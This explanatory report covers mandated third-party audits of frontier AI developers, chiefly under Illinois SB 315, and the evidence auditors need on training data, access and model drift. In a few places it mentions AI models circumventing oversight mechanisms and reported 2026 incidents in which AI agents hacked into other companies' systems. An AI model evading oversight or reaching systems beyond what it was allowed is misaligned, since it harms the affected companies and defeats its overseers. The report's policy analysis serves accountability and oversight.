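# Mandated Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Developers: The Evidence Needed on Training Data, Access and Drift

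## What the audit laws require

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent party examines whether the developer's claims and practices meet stated criteria, then issues a signed report. Companies have had their financial accounts audited this way for well over a century, but AI safety audits are new and have mostly been voluntary. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. No audit under the Act has yet taken place.

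The audited developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what an auditor can check depends on how the company makes a model and what traces that work leaves.

### How developers build a model, and what records remain

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, code and images through the network. The network predicts the next fragment of each passage, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The model's abilities are learned rather than programmed by hand, and they are stored in the weights, so anyone who copies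 the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). Training a network with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is the threshold that legislators in Illinois and Washington have set.

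After this first run, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's attempts and the training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. During this stage, the model learns to follow instructions, to decline some of them, and to work through long tasks with software tools. Developers may continue this training after release, so the weights behind a product can change while its name stays the same. During training they also save checkpoints, each a copy of the weights at a single moment. A project can produce a great many checkpoints, but customers use only a few of them.

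The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its behavior can still vary because it also depends on the instructions the developer places before each conversation, the filters around the model, and the documents, tools and passwords it can access. The same checkpoint poses different risks when it can log in to a company's code repository than when it runs in a chat window.

Two kinds of record, logs and hashes, come up throughout this subject. A log is a dated list of events that a computer system records as they happen, such as who opened a file, or when a training job started and on which data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and changing one weight in a trillion produces a different hash. Suppose a developer records the hash of a checkpoint in March, and an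 auditor recomputes it in November from the file on the developer's servers. If the two hashes match, the auditor knows the file is the same, but not whether the model is safe or whether the developer is using that file to serve customers.

An audit examines a company, and may use model evaluations as part of its evidence. A model evaluation measures what a model does. Evaluators might give a model two hundred virology problems and score its answers, and the score describes one checkpoint in one configuration. People often use "audit" for any outside test of a model, which blurs this distinction. A developer whose model scored alarmingly well on virology could still pass its audit because it had measured the danger, published the result and applied the safeguards it had promised. A company with a harmless model could fail because it had no usable records.

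### Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act

A "large frontier developer" must undergo an audit. The Illinois General Assembly defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally large model must publish a basic transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but does not need an auditor.

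A developer must retain an auditor annually from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the first report and doesn't specify what period an audit must cover. The duty to have a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work immediately would have almost no practice under the Act to review. The first informative reports may well date from 2029, though this is an inference from the dates.

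The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning all of Section 10. The main requirement is that developers write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

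Section 10 also requires developers to issue transparency reports with new models and to send summaries of risk from internal use to the state's emergency management agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit covers all of these provisions. It does not cover the Section 15 duty to report safety incidents to the state, but it does cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because a framework must address this.

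The Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase. In American financial auditing, it refers to a set of written rules. Frontier AI safety has no rules of the same standing, so for now auditors will have to borrow from other fields, where established standards require conclusions to rest on evidence rather than on the company's word. The Act is more specific about who may do the work. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

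Access is where the practical weight lies. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the only materials the Act specifies are the unredacted versions of what the developer has published. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records. An auditor who wants to run tests on a model, interview the engineer who approves access requests or watch a safeguard operate will have to argue that the phrase stretches that far. It may. The legislature also demanded "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", and it is hard to see how anyone could write such an assessment from policy documents alone. (A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure, such as an approval that staff need before they copy weights.)

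The developer may, however, impose security protocols to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The listed examples are restrictions on taking notes and on copying, retaining or removing materials, a requirement to review materials on the developer's premises, and confidentiality terms. These govern how the auditor handles material and do not let the developer withhold it. But a ban on notes and copies could leave an auditor with little in the working papers to support a signed conclusion, and the Act has no procedure for deciding when a protocol is too restrictive.

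The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there are material deviations, it must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must assess the internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. It must also list the personnel involved, disclose conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them, and describe the methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. The description of methodology could be important because it lets a reader see whether a finding of compliance came from records and tests or from interviews and slides.

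Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, and the developer must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Officials who ask for the report under Section 10(d) also receive a redacted copy. That section gives them no right to demand unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, although the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to obtain these documents sometimes, since it exempted them from freedom-of-information requests.

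Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to have an audit or to follow its own framework, so a report describing a material deviation could lead to an enforcement case.

### Where training data, access and drift come in

Section 10(d) does not list any records. The provisions on frontier developers mention training data only in defining a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set". They do not require access logs or prescribe a method for showing that a system is still the one the auditor examined. Drift is any departure, after an audit, from the exact model, configuration and behaviour that the audit covered. The closest the provisions come to addressing it is the phrase "substantially modified".

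Such records become relevant indirectly, through the duty to comply with the framework. Once a developer publishes a commitment there, an auditor has to check it, and any records that would show the developer kept it become reasonably necessary. No court or regulator has confirmed this reading of the text.

The first use of training records is to determine whether a model counts as a frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly counts computing for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that spends 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on pre-training and later adds 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning crosses the threshold, perhaps months after the original run ended. An auditor can verify the total only from records of every run in the model's lineage.

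A framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations to catastrophic risks, so two developers under the same statute could face quite different demands for evidence about their training data. If a company commits to removing papers on pathogen enhancement from its training data, its auditor would need the training manifest (the list of datasets, versions and hashes that went into the run) and the output of the filter. A company that relies entirely on teaching the finished model to refuse questions about pathogen enhancement has made no claim about its data, so its auditor has much weaker grounds for requesting that evidence.

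The most serious weakness of the Illinois design is that the developer writes a large part of the criteria for its own audit. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The Act limits this problem by requiring each framework to address ten topics, but does not remove it, because the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

The need for records of who can access the model follows most directly from the text. A framework must cover cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees and contractors, so their permissions and the logs of how they used them are relevant. "Unreleased" presumably excludes weights that a developer has published.

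Under the Act, unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that hurts nobody at the time does not trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline. The annual audit may then be the main way such a theft comes to light under the Act, provided the auditor checks logs as well as the security policy.

Frameworks must address the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This requirement brings in what a model can read or act on while it runs, because whether it could get round its overseers depends heavily on the tools, credentials and network connections it had. Without a record of these, a claim about that risk is difficult to assess. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’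 accord* recounts actual incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems.

A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, and its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer therefore sets its own criterion. An auditor can ask whether the developer applied it consistently, and the obvious evidence is a complete history of changes, including those the developer judged too small to disclose. The Act has no provision on whether last year's audit conclusion still holds for a model that has since changed.

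### Other regimes

A bill in Congress closely resembles the Illinois Act and would partly replace it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) together. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July 2026. As introduced, the bill differs from the Illinois Act in several ways that bear on evidence.

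| | Illinois SB 315 (statute) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of developer that needs an annual audit | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| What the annual audit covers | All of Section 10 | The developer's compliance with its own framework |
| Minimum content of frameworks | Ten topics in the statute | Topics in the bill, plus federal regulations |
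| Unauthorized access to weights | A critical incident if it causes death or injury | A critical incident in every case |
| Who sets the test for a "substantial" change to a model | The developer | A federal official, by regulation |
| Maximum civil penalty for breach of the audit duties | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill would also require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the same 36 months to retain an independent verification organization, a private body under federal licence. While the annual auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section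 Summary* (2026), verifiers would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had reported the deficiency and the developer had failed to fix it.

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 315 among its targets. That version now looks unlikely to pass. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte was still hoping for a committee hearing in November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the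 bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* suggests that compulsory audits have some industry support. The Illinois General Assembly also allowed developers to satisfy the state's requirements by complying with a federal law that the emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. One condition for designation is that the federal law require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

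Other states have not required developers to undergo an audit. In California, SB 813, AB 1405 and Executive Order N-9-26 concern who may audit or verify AI systems, but none of them requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor or verifier. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates the safety frameworks of large frontier developers. A separate State Assembly bill, which has gone to committee, would amend these rules to add third-party verification of a developer's compliance with its framework.

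The European Union relies on a public regulator, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these prove insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through programming interfaces or to source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act does not require a yearly audit of these providers like the one in Illinois, so the Commission may examine some providers more deeply than a private auditor would and others not at all.

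The arrangement with the earliest dates is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is a single page, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories agreed to maintain internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The Hindustan Times notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The words "auditor or evaluator" would also let a company commission model tests and leave its own practices unexamined. The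 Accord is still more direct than the Illinois Act in one respect, because the external auditor or evaluator is supposed to assess whether controls and monitoring are operating as intended, which a policy document cannot establish.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports deadlines from the White House statement that followed the officials' 3 December meeting with the signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. On this timetable, companies could hire auditors a month before the standards they are supposed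 to audit against are in place.

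## Why auditors ask for evidence rather than policy documents

An auditor can easily collect a frontier developer's policies, which will include a published safety framework and internal rules on testing, access and incidents. These documents are good evidence of what the company intended when it approved them. They do not show whether the company built the controls they describe, whether those controls ran all year, or what happened when a case arose that they should have stopped. Illinois auditors will have to say whether a developer "substantially complied" with its duties, which depends on what the developer did, so they will need evidence beyond its policies.

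Financial auditors have long had rules for this problem. These rules don't bind AI safety auditors, but they are an obvious place to borrow from.

### The tests of evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, sets the rules on evidence for those audits in *AS 1105*. Many other countries use or adapt International Standard on Auditing 500. The British version is *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the country's audit regulator. *AS 1105* and *ISA (UK) 500* apply nearly the same tests, and both treat audit evidence as any information an auditor uses in reaching a conclusion, including information that contradicts management.

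Evidence has to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is about quantity. An auditor needs more evidence when a matter is riskier, and less when the evidence is better. But under the PCAOB standard, an auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type, so more policy documents can't substitute for an access log.

Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which auditors divide into relevance and reliability. Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim, and it depends on the direction in which the auditor works. The FRC gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts. Checking the debts in the company's books won't reveal the missing ones, so the auditor has to start from unpaid invoices or later payments and work back to the books. Similarly, someone looking for AI models released without a safety review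 has to start from the servers that answer customers, because the release log may omit those models.

The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. Internal records are more reliable when the company has working controls over them. The FRC adds that a written record made at the time is better than a later oral account. In both standards, evidence that auditors obtain directly ranks above evidence they obtain indirectly.

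This last rule exists because each person or system between an event and the auditor can lose or change information. Suppose a security manager exports a spreadsheet of everyone who had permission to copy a model's weights. The auditor then depends on the manager's choice of dates and filters, which even an honest manager can get wrong, and on nobody having edited the file. If the auditor instead runs the query on the live system while an engineer watches, most of these risks disappear, but the auditor still depends on the system having recorded events correctly.

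The ranking has exceptions. The FRC warns that an independent source is not reliable if it lacks knowledge of the subject, which matters for AI because a developer's own staff often understand a model better than any outsider. Evidence that an auditor obtains directly is also poor if the test was badly designed.

Interviews with company staff help auditors find out where to look, but the PCAOB does not let them conclude from interviews alone that a control is effective. Watching staff at work is only a little better, because it covers a single moment and people may behave differently when an auditor is in the room. Auditors therefore rely mostly on inspecting records and on reperformance, which means independently repeating a procedure that staff originally performed.

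Most of the records in a frontier AI audit will be the developer's own. When auditors use information that a company produced, the PCAOB expects them to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both, and to check that it is detailed enough for the purpose. A newer requirement, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers electronic information that the company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company altered it or whether the controls over its handling work. A close AI equivalent would be an outside laboratory's evaluation report that the developer forwards as a PDF.

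The international rules are about to change as well. In August the IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards, with stronger requirements for judging the relevance and reliability of evidence. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text, so the wording could be only weeks old when the Illinois duty begins. The board deliberately chose general principles over technology-specific rules, and the final text is unlikely to specify which records to request about a model checkpoint.

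### Design and operating effectiveness

A control can fail because people did not follow a sound procedure or because they followed one that could not have worked. Auditors therefore judge a control's design separately from its operating effectiveness, which means whether it worked throughout a period.

Software and cloud companies already buy reports that make this distinction. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. A company could switch on a control on 29 June, receive a clean Type 1 report for 30 June and switch the control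 off on 1 July, and the report would still be accurate.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) gives an example from a security specialist. One reviewer checks that a company has a strong password policy, while another tries to create an account with a weak password. The second reviewer learns whether the system enforced the policy on the day of the attempt. To cover the whole year, the reviewer would also need the history of the password settings, or a list of accounts with the date and strength of each password change.

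Before testing how a control operated, auditors have to decide what its failure would look like. The FRC describes how they identify which conditions indicate that the control was performed and which indicate a departure from it, then test whether those conditions are present.

### From a policy to a rerun test

A developer's framework might include the rule "No model is released before its safety tests are reviewed." An auditor first has to make this testable. "Released" could mean a public launch, a preview for ten customers or use by the company's own engineers, and the policy may not name the tests or the reviewer. If the auditor and developer don't settle these points before looking at any records, the company can explain away almost any awkward result later. A testable version might be that a designated reviewer approved the results for this exact checkpoint before any user could access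 it. A missing approval, a late one or one for a different checkpoint would each count as an exception.

The next record is the release log, which lists what the company put into service and when. The auditor compares it with records created for other purposes, such as customer bills and the deployment system's history. If customers paid to use a model that is missing from the log, the auditor has found a problem before checking any approvals.

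For each release, the auditor then compares when the tests finished, when the reviewer approved the results, and when the model answered its first request from a user. Suppose the tests finished on Monday night, and the records for Tuesday show the first request at 14:05 and the approval at 16:40. All the paperwork exists, but the company appears to have broken its rule. If the approval system records Universal Time and the deployment system uses California summer time, however, the reviewer signed at 9:40 in the morning, and the order was correct. The auditor therefore has to know how each system records time. It also helps if the times come from systems that the release team cannot edit, because a date typed into a form is little more than a management representation (a formal statement by the company, with no independent proof).

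A timestamp can show that someone approved a release without showing that they reviewed it. If the reviewer approved a ninety-page report two minutes after receiving it, the auditor would want to see comments or meeting notes and to talk to the reviewer. The auditor would also ask about releases that the reviewer delayed or refused. A year without any could mean that every model was ready, or that the review doesn't stop models that aren't ready.

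Finally, the auditor reruns one of the tests on the checkpoint listed in the test records, with the same questions and settings. Matching hashes can confirm that this checkpoint is the one the company released. If the developer recorded a score of 31 per cent on a test of dangerous biology knowledge and the rerun gives 30, the record looks sound, since a model's answers usually vary a little between runs. A rerun score of 55 would need an explanation. The company may have tested an earlier checkpoint, used weaker prompts, or run the test several times and kept the lowest score.

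The auditor now has good grounds for saying that the company tested this model as it claimed and reviewed the results in time. The auditor cannot tell from the timing records whether the biology test was a good measure of danger.

### What a clean sample proves

A developer that releases twenty models in a year can expect an auditor to check all twenty, but checking forty thousand staff access approvals by hand is not practical. The PCAOB standard lets auditors test every item, pick specific items or draw a sample. Testing everything suits a small number of important items, or checks a computer can perform. Picking suspicious cases is often the quickest way to find problems, but the auditor cannot extend the results to the untested cases.

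A random sample does allow such a projection. If a control failed in a share p of all cases, the chance that one randomly chosen case is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Random cases checked, with no exceptions | Failure rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
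|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Twenty-five clean cases give only limited reassurance, because a control that fails one time in nine would still produce that result in about one audit out of twenty. A single failure among 59 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 5 per cent to about 7.8 per cent.

The formula assumes that the auditor selects cases at random and recognizes every failure in the sample. It also assumes that the population is much larger than the sample; if it isn't, the true bound is somewhat lower. The result applies only to the period the cases came from, so it doesn't show that the control will work next year.

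Above all, the auditor needs a complete population to sample from. Suppose staff log 400 copies of a checkpoint, all properly approved, and make another 30 without approval or a log entry. The true failure rate is 7 per cent, but an auditor could check all 400 entries without finding a failure. Auditors therefore spend a lot of time comparing a company's lists with other records before they sample anything.

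A low failure rate can be misleading even when the records cover every release. If one release in four hundred skipped its review, the failure rate is only 0.25%, but that release may have been the most dangerous model of the year. Auditors would do well to examine the highest-risk cases individually as well as drawing a sample.

### Privacy assessments under Federal Trade Commission orders

The United States has already required outside reviews of technology companies' internal controls, and the early results were discouraging. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled privacy cases against Google and Facebook with orders dating from 2011 and 2012. The orders required both companies to set up privacy programs and hire an independent professional to assess those programs every two years. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the auditors would make sure the companies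 were meeting the commitments in their privacy policies.

Gray compared such statements with the assessments themselves, which were public only in heavily redacted versions. Google's assessor had evaluated seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy program, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The supporting evidence included a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue arose. According to Gray, the assessor only had to find some evidence that each point existed in practice.

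Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls, and the Daily Herald noted that it had been free to choose its own reviewer. PwC's 2017 assessment, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018) published after a freedom-of-information request, concluded that the controls had operated effectively throughout the reporting period. PwC measured them against "Company-specific criteria" in a document called "Management's Assertion". According to correspondence in another EPIC release, the whole program consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge* points out that by the time PwC reported, Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC.

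Gray's main criticism was that such assessments can be circular, because the assessor certifies a privacy program on the strength of management's assertion that it is reasonable. She also quoted a security specialist who compared a similar certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier merely attests that the company cleared it. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle had complained in 2016 that many people in the policy world mistakenly thought these assessments were as rigorous as formal audits.

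The charge of circularity is partly unfair, or at least hard to prove. In this kind of engagement, the assessor tests management's assertion, so referring to it does not necessarily mean taking it on trust. PwC wrote that it had conducted an examination under AICPA standards, but the redactions make it difficult for an outsider to judge how much testing that involved. The high-jump criticism is harder to answer, because even perfect tests of 61 controls would cover only those controls. Gray observed that FTC privacy cases usually arose from something the company had overlooked or failed to disclose adequately, and a list drawn up by management is unlikely to reveal what management has overlooked.

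According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), the FTC was reviewing its light-touch approach by March 2019. That July the FTC (2019) filed a new order against Facebook, which a federal court entered in FTC proceedings on 23 April 2020. The order bars assessors from basing any finding "primarily" on assertions or attestations by Facebook's management, and they must sign a statement that they have not done so. They must also identify the specific evidence they examined, including documents, samples, tests and interviews, and explain why it is sufficient. They must keep their documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a written request, and they may not withhold anything as a trade secret.

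To address the problem of the company setting its own standard, the order also specified safeguards that Facebook's program had to contain. These included a privacy review before each new or modified product, with a written record of the risks, the safeguards and the decision. This review closely resembles the safety review in the AI example, and it requires the company to create records that an assessor can later test. In other cases, the FTC began writing similar demands for evidence into its data-security orders.

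The word "primarily" is still open to dispute. An FTC fact sheet on the Facebook order said the assessor must not rely "solely" on what management says, which is an even looser standard. But the order states explicitly that management's word is not enough, whereas auditors have to infer this from the Illinois Act.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them. The Illinois Act does not use these levels. Several of the paper's authors work at organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if the auditing industry grew.

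At the lowest level, auditors mostly use the model through the same interface as customers. Higher levels allow partial ("gray-box") and then full ("white-box") access to the model's inner workings. The highest level would add technical proof, including signed statements from secure hardware about what it is running and tamper-evident logs, in which anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry.

| Level | Main evidence | Failures an auditor could detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
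|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of tests through the interface; company documents and written representations; key interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments; rerun evaluations | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of results; basic security failures | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
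| AAL-3, high | White-box access for several years; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; proof from hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

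Brundage and colleagues report "very high uncertainty" about the costs. The readiness dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 also look optimistic, because they depended on large investments beginning soon, and the proposal describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

For Illinois, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 largely accepts the company's statements and cannot detect gaps between its documentation and what its staff do. An Illinois auditor has to report such gaps. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not regard AAL-1 work as an audit, but they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million, roughly 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer under the Illinois Act.

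The release example is mostly AAL-2 work. The auditor examines checklists and decision records, reruns a sample of tests and confirms that the company followed its procedure for a particular release. Auditors at this level still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss an entire model that the company had never mentioned, which is the incomplete-population problem. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment of this kind, but the proposal requires someone other than the audited company to fund it. Illinois developers will hire their own auditors, so an audit there would probably fall short of AAL-3 for that reason alone.

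A single grade for the whole report can also hide differences in the strength of the evidence. An auditor might have months of logs on who could copy the weights but only a written assurance about the training data. A separate grade for each major conclusion would be more informative.

### The box-ticking objection

A developer could review every safety test before every release, keep perfect records and still use tests that miss the danger. An auditor would correctly find that the control had operated effectively, and much of the public would take this to mean that the model was safe. Once staff know which records the auditor will request, they also have a reason to produce them whether or not the underlying work was any good, and managers may come to prefer controls that leave tidy evidence. Google's seven points suggest how little such an audit can require, and Brundage and colleagues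 themselves worry that AI auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

Brundage and colleagues argue that spending the money on testing models instead would produce errors of its own, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. The public model might behave well while engineers use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. The settings around a model can also change after its test. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of a system that makes long chains of tool calls. And a company may guard its public service carefully but protect the weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

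For these reasons they want the lead auditor to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Examining one can reveal a problem in another. For instance, if a developer can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained a model it didn't mention to the auditor.

This is a convincing case against replacing audits with model tests, but a weaker defense against box-ticking, because an audit of the whole company can still be reduced to a checklist. Other parts of the proposal address that objection more directly. Auditors would set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's, and would compare its practices with the best in the industry. A new body modeled on the PCAOB would check the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation.

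Illinois has not created such a body, and developers there still set much of the standard they are audited against. But the Act requires an assessment of internal controls, which can include how those controls are designed. If an auditor finds that staff reviewed the results of a weak test as required, the auditor could report both that the company followed its framework and that the control was badly designed.

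## The records an audit needs on training data

Auditors cannot reliably tell from a model's weights which documents the developer used in training, so they depend on records the developer made while collecting the data and running the training. The most important is the training manifest, which lists the datasets used in a training run. Each listed dataset also needs a provenance record of where the data came from and everything the developer has done to it since.

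No statute or established auditing standard prescribes what a frontier model's manifest must contain. The fields described here follow from the questions an auditor would have to answer, and some voluntary guidance overlaps with them. For example, auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry checklist, review dataset licences and data supplier contracts. They also compare the company's model inventory with its training job logs and check that engineers sign and version the weights.

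### What a manifest should contain

Each entry needs the source of the data and the date the developer obtained it, because a website's content may change within a month. It also needs the developer's right to use the data, such as a licence or a user's consent. A hash identifies the exact version of the data. Engineers usually split a large corpus across thousands of files, but they can hash each file and then hash the list of hashes, so that a single hash identifies the whole corpus.

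If the developer filtered a dataset, its entry in the manifest should give the filter's version and settings and the number of items before and after filtering. The entry should also name the person who approved the dataset for training and, if a model wrote any of the data, identify the checkpoint used. Because developers often repeat the text they consider best, the manifest should give the number of times the training run used each dataset.

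| Stage | Source, date and rights | What to hash | Filters and counts | Approver and generating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web address and crawl date, or supplier and contract; publishers' opt-outs | Raw files and final training files | Each filter's version and cut-off; documents in and out | Head of data; the model behind any synthetic text |
| Instruction examples | Contractor, user or model; date; contract or consent | Requests and answers | Version of the quality checks; examples received and used | Head of fine-tuning; the model that drafted any answers |
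| Human preference data | Rating firm, dates and contract | Prompts, competing answers, choices and rating instructions | Version of the rules for discarding ratings; comparisons collected and used | Whoever approved the rating instructions; the checkpoint that wrote the answers |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Author or supplier, date and software licence | Task, software environment and grader | Version of the checks for faulty tasks; tasks proposed and used | Whoever approved the grader; any model that wrote tasks or graded attempts |
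| Data written by other models | Model's owner, date and terms of use | Prompts and outputs | Version of the output filter; items generated and kept | Whoever approved the generator; its exact checkpoint, instructions and settings |

Pretraining can involve billions of documents, so nobody can approve them individually. The approver instead approves a source and a filter, and the auditor has to test whether both deserved approval. Instruction examples, which pair a request with a good answer, are far fewer, so an auditor can read a useful share of them, along with the guidelines their writers followed.

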